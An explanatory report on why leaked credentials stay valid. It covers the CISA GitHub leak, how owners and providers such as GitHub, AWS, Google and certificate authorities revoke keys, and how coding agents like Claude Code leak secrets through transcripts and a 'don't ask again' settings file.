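CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, took days to revoke its leaked credentials after the press reported the leak. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a contractor created the public GitHub repository that held them on 13 November 2025 and had switched off push protection, GitHub's check for credentials in uploads. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspected that the contractor was using GitHub to copy work between an office laptop and a home computer. CISA later said the contractor had uploaded the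 agency's code to set up cloud systems independently.

Krebs reports that nine automated warnings from GitGuardian went unanswered. A GitGuardian researcher blamed CISA for ignoring them, but GitGuardian's system normally alerts the account that made the upload, so the warnings may have reached only the contractor. The researcher also emailed the contractor and tried CISA's form for reporting software flaws, then contacted a journalist on 15 May 2026.

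The repository went offline soon after the journalist contacted CISA, but the administrator keys to GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers, worked for another 48 hours. On 20 May, Truffle Security found that a private key for a GitHub App was still valid. Ayrey explains in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* that a thief could have used it to read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations and to connect a malicious build server. The journalist passed on the warning, and by the next day the key no longer worked. On 22 May, a week after the first alert, CISA was still replacing other credentials, according to a second report by Krebs on Security (2026).

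Ayrey counted more than ten different procedures that CISA had to follow, involving at least six suppliers, for cloud keys, database passwords, web certificates and tokens for several security products. CISA gave a similar explanation, saying that its systems were complex and connected to those of other agencies and companies. It also had no response plan for a leak on GitHub or in the cloud, so staff had to write one during the first stage of the incident. CISA then replaced every credential in the environments that the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked, which was sensible but added to the work.

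CISA says its logs show that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. The first claim can't be literally true, because Caturegli logged in to three GovCloud accounts and Ayrey's company used the GitHub key to test whether the credentials worked. CISA may have meant that it found no malicious use, but its logs cannot show who copied the repository while it was public.

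On 19 May, Senator Maggie Hassan and Representatives Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez wrote to CISA asking how the leak had happened. Hassan noted that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff. CISA did not mention staffing in its published account, so it is unclear how much the losses slowed the response.

### Owners who don't know, and keys without an owner

According to The Hacker News (2025), leaked credentials may stay valid because their owners don't know about the leak, or because they know but lack the staff, procedures or urgency to revoke the credentials.

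Of the 53 operators who acknowledged the warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the exposure. About 14 responses came from people who had known, including one who wrote that the problem had "regrettably remained unaddressed". The replies came from a small and probably unrepresentative share of the 1,729 websites that received an email. Most operators never replied, but some acted anyway, including a national energy company and a supplier of software to a country's major banks, which revoked their credentials.

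Other warnings have been little more effective. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys that matched their web certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificate authorities eventually revoked all the affected certificates.

A warning can also reach someone who can't act on it. Truffle Security points out that the developer who leaked a token often doesn't have permission to revoke it, for example because another team manages the shared account it belongs to. The developer then has to find that team and persuade it to treat the leak as urgent.

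Contractors and former employees make it harder to find the responsible person. GitGuardian found that developers linked to 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 credentials that it rated critical or highly sensitive. Consultants hold keys for many clients, so investigators often can't tell whose key has leaked. One company told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed its credentials, and that they remained exposed because it had built its current platform from a copy of the old code.

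*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) cites a key that Toyota left valid for more than five years after somebody published it in 2017. The key was for a data server behind T-Connect, a service that lets drivers control parts of their car from a phone. The leak affected the accounts of 296,019 customers.

### Fear of breaking something

On the web page for its 2026 report, GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked credentials in place because they can't replace them without risking an outage. The full report explains that companies copy the same key into build systems, several repositories, container images and suppliers' systems, so an engineer replacing it can easily miss a copy. Leaving the key alone causes no visible harm unless a thief uses it.

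This explanation is plausible, but the retest cannot confirm it because it records only whether a credential works, not why the owner left it alone. GitGuardian's data from customers of its credential-management product gives some indirect support. Of the problems it flagged, 60.4% were credentials overdue for replacement and 15.6% were duplicates, both of which would make a sudden replacement harder.

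Demir and colleagues found that websites among the 50,000 most popular revoked leaked credentials less often than moderately popular sites did, although popular sites were generally better at removing them from their pages. The researchers suggest this is because large sites use the same credential in more places. The least popular sites also revoked credentials less often, and the researchers suspect that their operators lack the necessary skills or staff.

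A leaked key may stay valid because its owner has abandoned the project and has no reason to look at it again. If no program uses the key any more, the owner could revoke it without breaking anything, so fear of an outage can't explain why it is still valid.

In 2021, Krause and colleagues surveyed 109 developers about leaked secrets, and 30.3% had encountered one. In 2022, they interviewed 14 developers, all of whom had experienced a leak. Most of those who had encountered leaks described several difficulties with preventing or repairing them, including judging how much risk a leaked secret posed. Developers also wanted remedies that were easy to adopt. It is understandable that developers put off revocation if they can't estimate the damage from a leak but can easily imagine revocation taking the website down.

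The survey is more useful for understanding developers' difficulties than for estimating how many of them revoke their keys. Fifty of the participants were paid freelancers. The other 59 accepted an invitation sent to 5,310 GitHub users, so they may have been unusually interested in security. The results also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Removing the copy and stopping there

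Many developers do respond to a leak, but only by deleting the visible copy. In more than half of the cases in Leon's 2023 study where a key disappeared from GitHub, the key still worked. Truffle Security later used the histories of GitLab and Bitbucket repositories to see what developers had tried:

- 63.7% of developers had made no attempt at a repair.
- In 33% of repositories with a working credential, somebody had replaced the credential in the current file, which left it in the history.
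- In 5.9%, a developer had fixed the problem and then put the same or another credential back into the code.
- In 2.3%, the owner had deleted the repository or made it private.
- In 0.9%, the owner had rewritten the history.

The figures add up to more than 100%, so the groups must overlap or the percentages must be of different totals. They also cover only credentials that still worked when the company scanned the sites. Because they leave out keys that developers had already revoked, they can't show what a typical developer does after a leak.

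Lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why developers delete leaked credentials more often than they revoke them. Leon attributes this to a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how to deal with a leak, which is probably true of many developers, because copies survive in places they don't know about. But a developer can also delete a key knowing that it still works, perhaps because they lack permission to revoke it, or because they intend to replace it later and never do. The operators in Demir and colleagues' study removed credentials about twice as often as they revoked them, even though they had received an email recommending revocation.

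### Keys that seem harmless

Some owners leave a key working because they believe nobody could do much harm with it. Nine of the responses to Demir and colleagues described an exposed key as safe, either because it was meant to be public or because it could only read data. One company had deliberately published an AWS credential that could only add records to a single data stream. The company accepted that strangers might submit junk or increase its bill, and judged that a more secure design would cost more than it was worth.

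Unlike that company, several others did not know what their credentials could do. The developer of software for a radio transmitter used in drones and toys said that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the token gave full access to the repositories, and revoked it. A thief could have used that access to insert malicious code into the devices' software.

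A key that did not need to be secret when its owner published it can also become sensitive later. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. A business that wanted a map on its website pasted a key into the page, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key to identify the project and bill its owner. A stranger could use the key to run up map charges, but not to access private data.

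Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* shows how a key that was safe to publish can become sensitive. Google groups a customer's services and keys into projects, and an unrestricted key works for every service enabled in its project. Suppose a company published a map key on its website in 2022, and three years later one of its developers enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same project. The published key would then work for Gemini too. A stranger could use it to read files the company had uploaded to Gemini or to run AI models at the company's expense. Google did not warn the owner that the key's scope had grown.

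Leon searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys of this kind. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When Leon reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the system was working as intended. It reclassified it as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own websites.

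According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to reject all keys of the older type by September and replace them with keys that work only for Gemini by default. The article also cites people who reported large bills, including a developer on Reddit who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. These bills are self-reported, and it isn't clear that every stolen key had first been published for maps.

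The owner needed to restrict the public key to maps and use a separate, private key for Gemini. Replacing the map key would not have solved the problem, because the replacement also has to appear on the web page. Owners who decide that a published key is harmless need to check again what it can access whenever they add a service to the account.

### Should owners fix only the credentials that still work?

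A large company may have thousands of suspected leaks and too few people to investigate them all. It can test each credential with its provider and deal only with those that work. Demir and colleagues sent warnings only about credentials that passed this test, since about 99.9% of the strings they found had failed. Leon's instructions for Google customers also use a scanner setting that reports only confirmed credentials.

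GitGuardian argues that testing whether credentials still work leaves too much out. By its figures, 46% of critical secrets are of types it has no automatic test for. Generic secrets, which it links to 35% of critical incidents, are the hardest to test because nothing in the string identifies the system that accepts it. GitGuardian also considers about 10% of working credentials low-impact, for example because they open only a test environment, so a company that revokes every working credential may spend time on keys that hardly matter.

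The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that ranks leaks by risk. The figures come from its own business customers and risk score. A secret counts as critical if it scores at least 85 out of 100, so a different formula could produce a very different percentage. Truffle Security has the opposite interest, because it sells a scanner whose main attraction is testing credentials.

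GitGuardian's data also shows why companies want to filter leaked secrets. Of 1.3 million secrets that it could not test, GitGuardian rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk, together about 7% of the total. A company that treated every untested secret as an emergency would spend most of its time on less serious ones.

The CISA leak supports GitGuardian's main point. Standard scanners labelled the GitHub App key as an ordinary private key, like dozens of others in the repository. Truffle Security had to combine it with an ID number from another file and log in to GitHub to find out what it opened. A team that looked only at credentials that scanners had confirmed automatically could have missed one of the most powerful keys in the leak.

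A credential that can't be tested should be handled differently from one that fails a test. If the provider rejects a key, the owner can usually give it low priority after confirming that the test reached the right service. If no test exists, the credential may still work. An outside scanner may be unable to test a database password, but the company that runs the database can check whether the account is active and what it can access. A confirmed credential with wide access should come first, and an untested one that appears to belong to an important system should come before a working key to an empty test account.

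## Who else can revoke a credential if its owner does not?

A provider can revoke a leaked credential without waiting for the owner, but it first has to learn of the leak. GitHub and some other code hosts scan public code for credentials and report any they find to the providers that issued them, and many providers revoke the credentials immediately. The authority that issued a web certificate must revoke it within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the certificate's private key has leaked.

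### How a report reaches the provider

Resend is a service that sends email for other companies' programs. In July 2026 it joined GitHub's programme for reporting leaked credentials, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026). GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* describes what should happen if a developer now pushes a Resend key to a public repository:

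1. GitHub compares the new files with a pattern that Resend supplied when it joined. It also checks comments, wiki pages and public npm packages.
2. If a string matches, GitHub sends Resend the string, its type and usually the address of the page. GitHub signs the message so that Resend can reject forged reports.
3. Resend checks whether the string is a real key.
4. Resend revokes the key or warns its owner.

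GitHub advises providers to treat every key it reports as compromised, but each provider decides how to respond. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, a provider may revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the owner, depending on the risk.

GitHub (2021) said the process took a few seconds from start to finish, and that 36 providers had joined since 2018. In May 2024 an employee of Patients Know Best, a health-records company, accidentally included a GitHub token in a public comment. GitHub revoked it within ten minutes, and the company's logs showed no suspicious activity, according to *2024-05-24 Accidentally exposing github PAT* (Patients Know Best, 2024). But AWS took between 22 seconds and nine hours to restrict test keys that researchers planted.

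Providers don't hear about leaks in private repositories this way. If the owner has switched on scanning there, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who made the commit, and they have to deal with the key themselves.

### Why passwords escape

GitHub can report a key only if it can tell who issued it. It recommends that providers begin their keys with a unique prefix that identifies the provider, follow it with a long random string, and include a 32-bit checksum, which is a short code calculated from the rest of the key. The checksum helps rule out strings that only look like keys, such as invented examples in a manual, because a made-up string has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing the right code.

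A scanner picks up many unrelated strings if the credentials it searches for have no distinctive format. This happened when Demir and colleagues scanned for GitHub tokens. GitHub's newer tokens start with prefixes such as "ghp_", which makes false matches much less likely.

A password such as "Winter2024!" could open a database, an email account or an office router. A scanner may infer from the surrounding code that it is a password, but the string doesn't identify the system that accepts it, so GitHub has nobody to notify. If the password opens a company's own database, the company is the provider, so a report would go back to the organisation that leaked it. Generic secrets like this made up almost 45% of GitGuardian's 2025 count, and usually only their owners can revoke them.

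### What providers do with a reported key

Many providers revoke leaked keys themselves. GitHub revokes its own tokens when somebody pushes them to a public repository or gist, and nobody can restore them, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. npm checks tokens that GitHub reports, revokes the valid ones and emails the package's maintainer, as npm's *Protecting Package Publishers* explains. It also searches published packages for tokens, which spread quickly because other sites copy new packages (npm's *Automated token revocation for when you accidentally publish a token*). In May 2026, after a wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, npm invalidated a whole class of tokens that could publish packages without a second login step, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Publishers then had to replace those tokens in their automated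 systems.

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also cancel leaked keys. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* says the company automatically deactivates a key when GitHub finds it in a public repository, then emails the user. OpenAI says it immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. OpenAI's policy covers more places, but it only works if OpenAI finds the key. Demir and colleagues found working OpenAI keys on public websites in 2025, so the company had either missed those keys or not yet adopted the policy.

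Google Cloud has disabled leaked service account keys by default since June 2024, but customers can choose a different setting, WAIT_FOR_ABUSE. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* explains that under this setting, Google warns the customer but normally leaves the key working unless somebody uses it in a way that harms Google's platform. Google strongly recommends the default. The policy covers service account keys and API keys tied to a service account, but does not mention the ordinary API keys that businesses put on web pages for maps.

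A few providers only send a warning. Cloudsmith, which stores software packages for companies, tells the user and the workspace's owners about the leak and leaves them to revoke the key.

The code host matters as well as the provider. GitHub reports leaks in public repositories for free, but GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* lists the equivalent feature only for Ultimate, its top paid tier. A developer who leaks an AWS key on a free GitLab account may get no help from GitLab or AWS.

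### What AWS's quarantine leaves open

AWS restricts a leaked key without revoking it, by attaching a "quarantine" policy to the user the key belongs to. The current policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks that user from starting servers, creating users and keys, running AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service, and reading or deleting files in its main storage service. AWS says it wants to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources", but a program that uses the key to read stored files would fail.

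Corey Quinn, a cloud cost consultant, thinks this is too weak. In a column for The Register, which appears in ThreatCluster's *AWS security makes an inscrutable choice*, Quinn writes that the policy may still let an intruder damage databases, run commands on existing servers, read stored passwords and switch off the audit log. The intruder may also be able to take on another role in the account, which has its own permissions and may not be under quarantine.

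The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that Quinn was interpreting a published policy and did not demonstrate an attack. The list also applies only to keys that already had these permissions, since a quarantine can't add any. A key that could only read one folder is nearly useless once AWS blocks file reading, but an administrator's key remains dangerous.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked when the company retested them in August 2026. Of those, 242 belonged to company users with administrator access and 526 were companies' root keys, which control an entire account. According to AWS's documentation, the quarantine attaches to users, groups and roles. A root key belongs to the account itself, so the quarantine presumably can't restrict it.

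ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that only 929 of the 7,590 active users in the test were under quarantine. AWS may never have heard about many of the others, because the largest source of keys was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, which GitHub's scanner doesn't cover. Of the quarantined users, 112 had a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so AWS had restricted those users and notified the owners at least three years earlier, and the keys still worked.

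### Can a stranger have a token revoked?

Anyone who finds a GitHub token can have GitHub revoke it. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a web address that accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request and requires no login. GitHub revokes the valid tokens and tells their owners, but can't say who made the report. To limit abuse, GitHub allows only 60 requests an hour.

The service accepts five types of token, including the personal access tokens that developers create for their own scripts. It does not accept the private keys that GitHub Apps use to log in, such as the one from the CISA leak. A stranger who finds one of these keys has to reach the owner to get it revoked.

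Inside a company, a colleague can report a leaked personal access token from a scanning alert, and GitHub then revokes it. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) recommends contacting the token's owner first if possible, and considering whether to create a replacement before reporting the token so that automated programs keep running.

Few providers have anything as simple. The security researcher Silas Cutler runs KeyDrop, which searches the internet for exposed API keys and tries to report them to the providers. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* says the project would work better if more companies made it easy to submit a report.

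### Web certificates and the 24-hour rule

Certificate authorities have less freedom than other providers because they follow rules from the CA/Browser Forum, a body of authorities and browser makers. Under the version adopted in CA/Browser Forum (2018), a private key is compromised once an unauthorised person has had access to it, even if nobody has misused it. The authority must then revoke the certificate within 24 hours of obtaining the evidence. A later text, *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, keeps the deadline but exempts short-lived certificates.

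A visitor's software may notice the revocation even later, because it can reuse a saved answer about a certificate until that answer expires, as Aaron Gable explained on a Mozilla mailing list in *Revocation method is missing by subCA* (2026).

Browser makers can punish an authority that is slow to revoke. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the authority Entrust, and many of Entrust's failures had involved late revocation, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). An authority that Chrome does not trust can hardly sell certificates for public websites.

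### The study of leaked private keys

In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) calculated the matching public keys for 945,560 private keys that had leaked on GitHub and Docker Hub since 2021, then searched public logs for certificates containing them. GitGuardian and Google tried warning the owners first and went to the certificate authorities only when that failed.

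They matched 42,690 keys, or 4.5%. The rest included keys for other purposes, such as SSH logins and software tests. On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still had a valid certificate.

Before the researchers intervened, only 80 certificates had been revoked, and only three of those revocations listed a compromised key as the reason. In about 22% of the cases the researchers checked against the live website, the site was already using a different certificate, so the owner had replaced the leaked one without revoking it.

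The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 companies, agencies and other contacts, and received 54 replies. That is about 3% of all contacts, though the paper reports a 9% response rate, which matches 54 out of the 600 organisations the researchers could identify. Bad addresses explain only part of the low response, because organisations identified with near certainty replied only 36% of the time. Three companies with programmes for reporting security flaws asked for proof that the leak had any impact.

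After three weeks, the researchers turned to the certificate authorities. None gave out its customers' contact details, but most offered to revoke the certificates. The researchers submitted 2,193 certificates to nine authorities and proved that they held the keys, typically by signing a message with each key. Most of the certificates were invalid within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*. This doesn't establish that every authority met the 24-hour limit.

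GitGuardian overstates the campaign's effect when it says that 97% of the problem was fixed. By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired, and a Mozilla database listed only 18.5% as revoked. Some of the expired certificates may also have been revoked, since the database checks expiry first. GitGuardian's remaining 3% are 84 certificates that the database still listed as good, including 27 from small authorities that had not acted. The researchers found another 78 valid certificates among those the database didn't cover, so at least 6% were still usable.

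### Should a provider act without asking the owner?

A provider usually doesn't know what depends on a key. Automatic revocation could stop a hospital's booking system or a shop's checkout at night, with nobody there to install a replacement key. Liu and Martucci (2024), in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, admitted that Google's policy could disrupt customers' live systems.

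The best-documented dispute over such an outage concerned certificates whose keys had not leaked. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found a flaw in how it had checked that customers controlled their web domains, as SecurityWeek (2024) explains. Under the rules, it had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. Alegeus, which runs benefits portals for US employers, sued, and about 20 hours after the revocation notice a court temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) lists loss of access to healthcare accounts among the harms Alegeus claimed. The order allowed a delay of up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

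DigiCert (2024) said that some operators of critical infrastructure also could not replace all their certificates in time without serious interruptions. After talking to browser makers, it gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August, five days after the first notice.

The risk of outages is therefore real, but the DigiCert case is weak evidence against revoking leaked keys. The flaw had not exposed Alegeus's private keys, so a few days' delay probably did the portals' users little harm. If the keys had been on GitHub, the same delay would have left those users open to impersonation and password theft. In April 2026 the authority SSL.com also had to revoke certificates over a procedural error that, it says, involved no compromise (*Compliance Update* (2026)). Both cases better support relaxing the deadline when no key has leaked.

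Some payment companies also accept the risk of an outage. Paddle has automatically revoked keys found in public GitHub repositories since November 2025, according to its *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys* (2025).

False matches are a smaller concern, because a provider can check a string against its own records before it acts, and can't revoke a key it never issued. A false match usually wastes a little of the provider's time. A genuine key that its owner published on purpose is a harder case. Demir and colleagues' study describes one such key, an AWS credential that could only add records to one data stream. Automatic revocation would have broken its owner's system, while AWS's quarantine would probably have left the system working.

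Malicious reports are also hard to make. GitHub signs its messages to providers, certificate authorities ask reporters to prove that they hold the private key, and GitHub's revocation service requires the token itself. Someone who can supply a working credential has usually shown that it leaked. A hostile employee could report a colleague's token to cause an outage, but could probably do more harm by using the token.

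A more serious objection is that some malware, including some versions of the Shai-Hulud worm, can delete files when a token stops working. A provider can't check that every infected machine is offline, so it has reason to identify the malware before revoking many tokens at once.

Providers have tried to reduce the harm by giving customers notice or a choice. Google announced its policy a month before it took effect and emailed customers about it. One customer complained in *[Action Advised] Automatically disable publicly exposed Service Account keys* that only accounts belonging to an "organisation" could opt out, and theirs did not belong to one. Letting the owner choose is also harder to defend when other people bear the risk, as a website's visitors do when its private key leaks.

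Warnings alone leave many keys working. Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?* reports that before the change, project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google tried to contact them. Replies to the certificate researchers were even rarer, and the age of AWS's oldest quarantined keys suggests that restricting a key doesn't always prompt its owner to act either.

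Restriction works better as a first step with a deadline. AWS could quarantine a key as soon as it learns of the leak, then deactivate it if the owner has not responded within, say, two weeks. An administrator can reactivate the key if an important program stops, so the outage could be short. AWS should deactivate administrator and root keys immediately, because an intruder can still do so much with them under quarantine.

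## How do coding agents leak credentials, and how often?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and uploads its work for a developer. It needs credentials for many of these tasks, and it can copy them into files that the developer never opens. Researchers have found thousands of credentials in such files on public sites. It is less clear that agents leak credentials more often than people do.

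### Why agents handle credentials at all

An agent often runs on the developer's computer under the developer's account, so it can open almost anything the developer can. That includes the project's settings files and environment variables (named values the computer passes to each program it starts), where developers often put keys to keep them out of the code. The agent can also use any command-line tool the developer has left logged in to GitHub or a cloud account.

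*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a typical example. A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look something up in a test database. The database requires a password, so the agent copies it from the project's configuration into the command it proposes to run. The developer approves the command and gets the answer.

The password started in one file, but it is now also in the command and in the transcript, a record of the session that many agents save. The language model usually runs on the AI company's servers, so the password has probably gone there too. If the developer told the agent not to ask about this command again, the password may also be in a list of approved commands. The copies on the developer's computer leak publicly when the developer or the agent uploads the files that contain them.

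### Leaks in commits that Claude Code helped to write

In the largest comparison of agents and people, GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the public GitHub commits Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as the human rate.

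GitGuardian's yearly and monthly figures conflict. The yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the rate in the worst month, which is impossible for an average. Claude Code's use also grew quickly through the autumn while its leak rate fell, which should have pulled the average well below the peak. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference, and may have calculated the two figures from different sets of commits. Claude Code's commits probably did leak more often in mid-2025, but "twice as often" is only a rough estimate for the year.

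The figures for early 2025 are also unreliable because so few people used the tool. GitGuardian counted 22 co-authored commits in January and 2.16 million in December. A single leaked secret in 22 commits would be a rate of 45 per 1,000 commits.

### Did the agent cause the extra leaks?

Part of the difference may come from the size of the commits. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits, and a longer commit has more room for a secret. If leaks rise in proportion to the amount of code, size alone would explain nearly all of a twofold difference. GitGuardian's report says in one place that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger.

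People who use agents may also differ from other developers. The number of active developers on public GitHub rose by a third in 2025, and many of the newcomers started with AI tools. A beginner may paste a key into the code with or without an agent. Beginners tend to start new projects, which need new keys for databases and other services. GitGuardian thinks developers who come to programming through AI favour ready-made services such as Supabase, which hosts databases. Leaks of Supabase credentials rose more than tenfold in a year.

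GitGuardian recognises most AI-assisted commits by a line at the end of the commit message that names the tool as a co-author. Developers can remove this line, and their commits then count as human. By December, the "human" group probably included a lot of unlabelled AI-written code, which may partly explain why the two groups' rates were similar.

GitGuardian suggests that the leak rate fell because models improved or people found better ways to use them, and notes that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the rate peaked in July and August and then declined steadily, so the fall seems to have begun before the release. The mix of users was changing quickly, which could also have affected the rate. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same developers similar tasks with and without an agent.

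It is also hard to tell who decided to upload the secret, because a co-author line doesn't show whether the developer read the changes and uploaded them personally or asked an agent to finish a task and commit everything, then never looked at the files. GitGuardian says the developer "remains firmly in control of the commit" and treats leaks as human decisions, but that fits the second case less well.

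Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala avoided some of these problems by studying only pull requests that agents had produced. *Trust but Verify* (Vaughan, 2026) describes their data as 4,022 pull requests, containing 16,112 file changes, from five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. The researchers found 74 genuine secrets, or fewer than two per 100 pull requests. Sixty of these later disappeared from the code without comment, so nobody reading the discussion would have learned that the credential needed revoking. This rate is not comparable with GitGuardian's because one pull request can contain many commits.

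Controlled tests are scarcer. Roleke ran a small experiment on how Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5 handled secrets, but newer models have since replaced both. Roleke also co-founded a company that sells a filter that removes credentials before they reach AI providers.

### Keys for the agent's own tools

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard introduced in late 2024, to connect to services that let them search the web, read a company's documents or query its database. The developer lists these services in a configuration file, and many of them require a key.

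GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when the company found them. They included keys for search services and full connection details for databases.

In many of these cases, the agent probably did not cause the leak. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular services told users to type the key directly into the configuration file. A developer who followed the guide and then uploaded the project would have published the key even if the agent had never run. The count therefore shows that people who use agents have more keys to leak, but it doesn't measure how often agents leak them.

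GitGuardian counted 1.28 million leaked keys to AI models and related services in 2025. This figure also doesn't show whether a person or an agent leaked each key.

Some agents also keep their notes and settings in a folder that users share. One is OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that spread very quickly in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that OpenClaw users had made public. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another set of credentials gave full control of a financial start-up's servers.

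### The "don't ask again" file

In early November 2026, the software security company Apiiro published a study of a file that Claude Code creates. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Claude Code by default asks the developer before it runs most commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in this file, settings.local.json in the project's ".claude" folder, and then runs matching commands without asking.

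The rule can be a general pattern, such as any command that starts with "npm test", or the exact command, including any password in it. A developer who permanently approves the database query in Cornelißen's example would save the database password in plain text. Apiiro reproduced this with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the newest models it tried, because the program saves the rule regardless of the model.

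The file grows as the developer approves more commands. According to Cornelißen, about one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, but fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes did. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, Christian (2026) describes finding 37 credentials among the approved commands during a routine clean-up of a Claude Code settings file.

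Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November. The counts below come from IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files found | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file | Not given | 734 more secrets in 509 repositories |
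| Settings files that teams share on purpose | 76,011 | 298 files with at least one secret |
| All of these, plus saved agent transcripts and similar files | Not given | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

Only 1.1% of the current files contained a secret, so most people who published the file exposed only a list of commands. The 734 secrets in older versions were usually there because somebody had deleted the file. In addition, 211 forks of 74 repositories contained the same secrets as the originals.

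The largest group was 379 database passwords. There were also 225 Supabase credentials, 43 server logins, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro linked the files to 63 organisations. One of them, a database company, had exposed an administrator key for its own cloud. A different file held the owner password to a database of medical records.

Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so its study can't show whether they still worked, though one company it warned confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it matched a provider's known format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. In either case, an AI reviewer had to agree. This rule excludes many invented examples. Apiiro sells security software, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but it published the low 1.1% figure, which makes the study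 easier to trust.

Half of the affected repositories had contained the file for at least 217 days, and 118 had contained it for more than a year. An individual secret may have been public for less time, because Claude Code keeps adding commands to a file after its first upload.

Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to save the full approved command in a project file by default. Other agents can leak credentials through their transcripts and notes, and Cornelißen advises teams to scan the folders that Cursor and Gemini create as well.

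### How a local file reaches GitHub

To keep the settings file off GitHub, Claude Code adds the filename to the developer's local list of files that Git should ignore. It does this when it first creates the file inside a Git repository. This normally works, but it has several gaps.

The list is stored on one computer rather than in the project, so Git may not ignore the file if a colleague clones the project onto another machine. The same can happen if a developer uses Claude Code in an ordinary folder and later turns it into a repository. Git also keeps tracking any file that somebody has already committed, even if the file is on the list, so each newly approved command goes into the next upload. Claude Code doesn't add the filename to the project's own ignore list, which would cover more of these cases.

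In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed Claude Code's settings file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. That seems likely, since Claude Code's built-in instructions warn it about uploading two other common credential files but don't mention this one. The count doesn't prove it in each case, because a developer may have selected the files, or the co-authored commit may not be the one that added the secret.

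Ordinary scanners missed many of the secrets. Apiiro ran two free scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Scanners can miss a password in the middle of a command because it can look like any other word.

### Anthropic's reply

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a Hacker News reply from Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was looking into prevention. He also wrote that the file should stay local and that, because Claude Code makes Git ignore it, "the files were manually created and checked in".

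That explanation is too broad. It doesn't cover a folder that later became a repository or a project cloned to a second computer, and it is hard to reconcile with the 539 repositories where Claude co-authored a change to the file. Cherny is right that developers shouldn't publish this file, but many of them probably don't know it exists.

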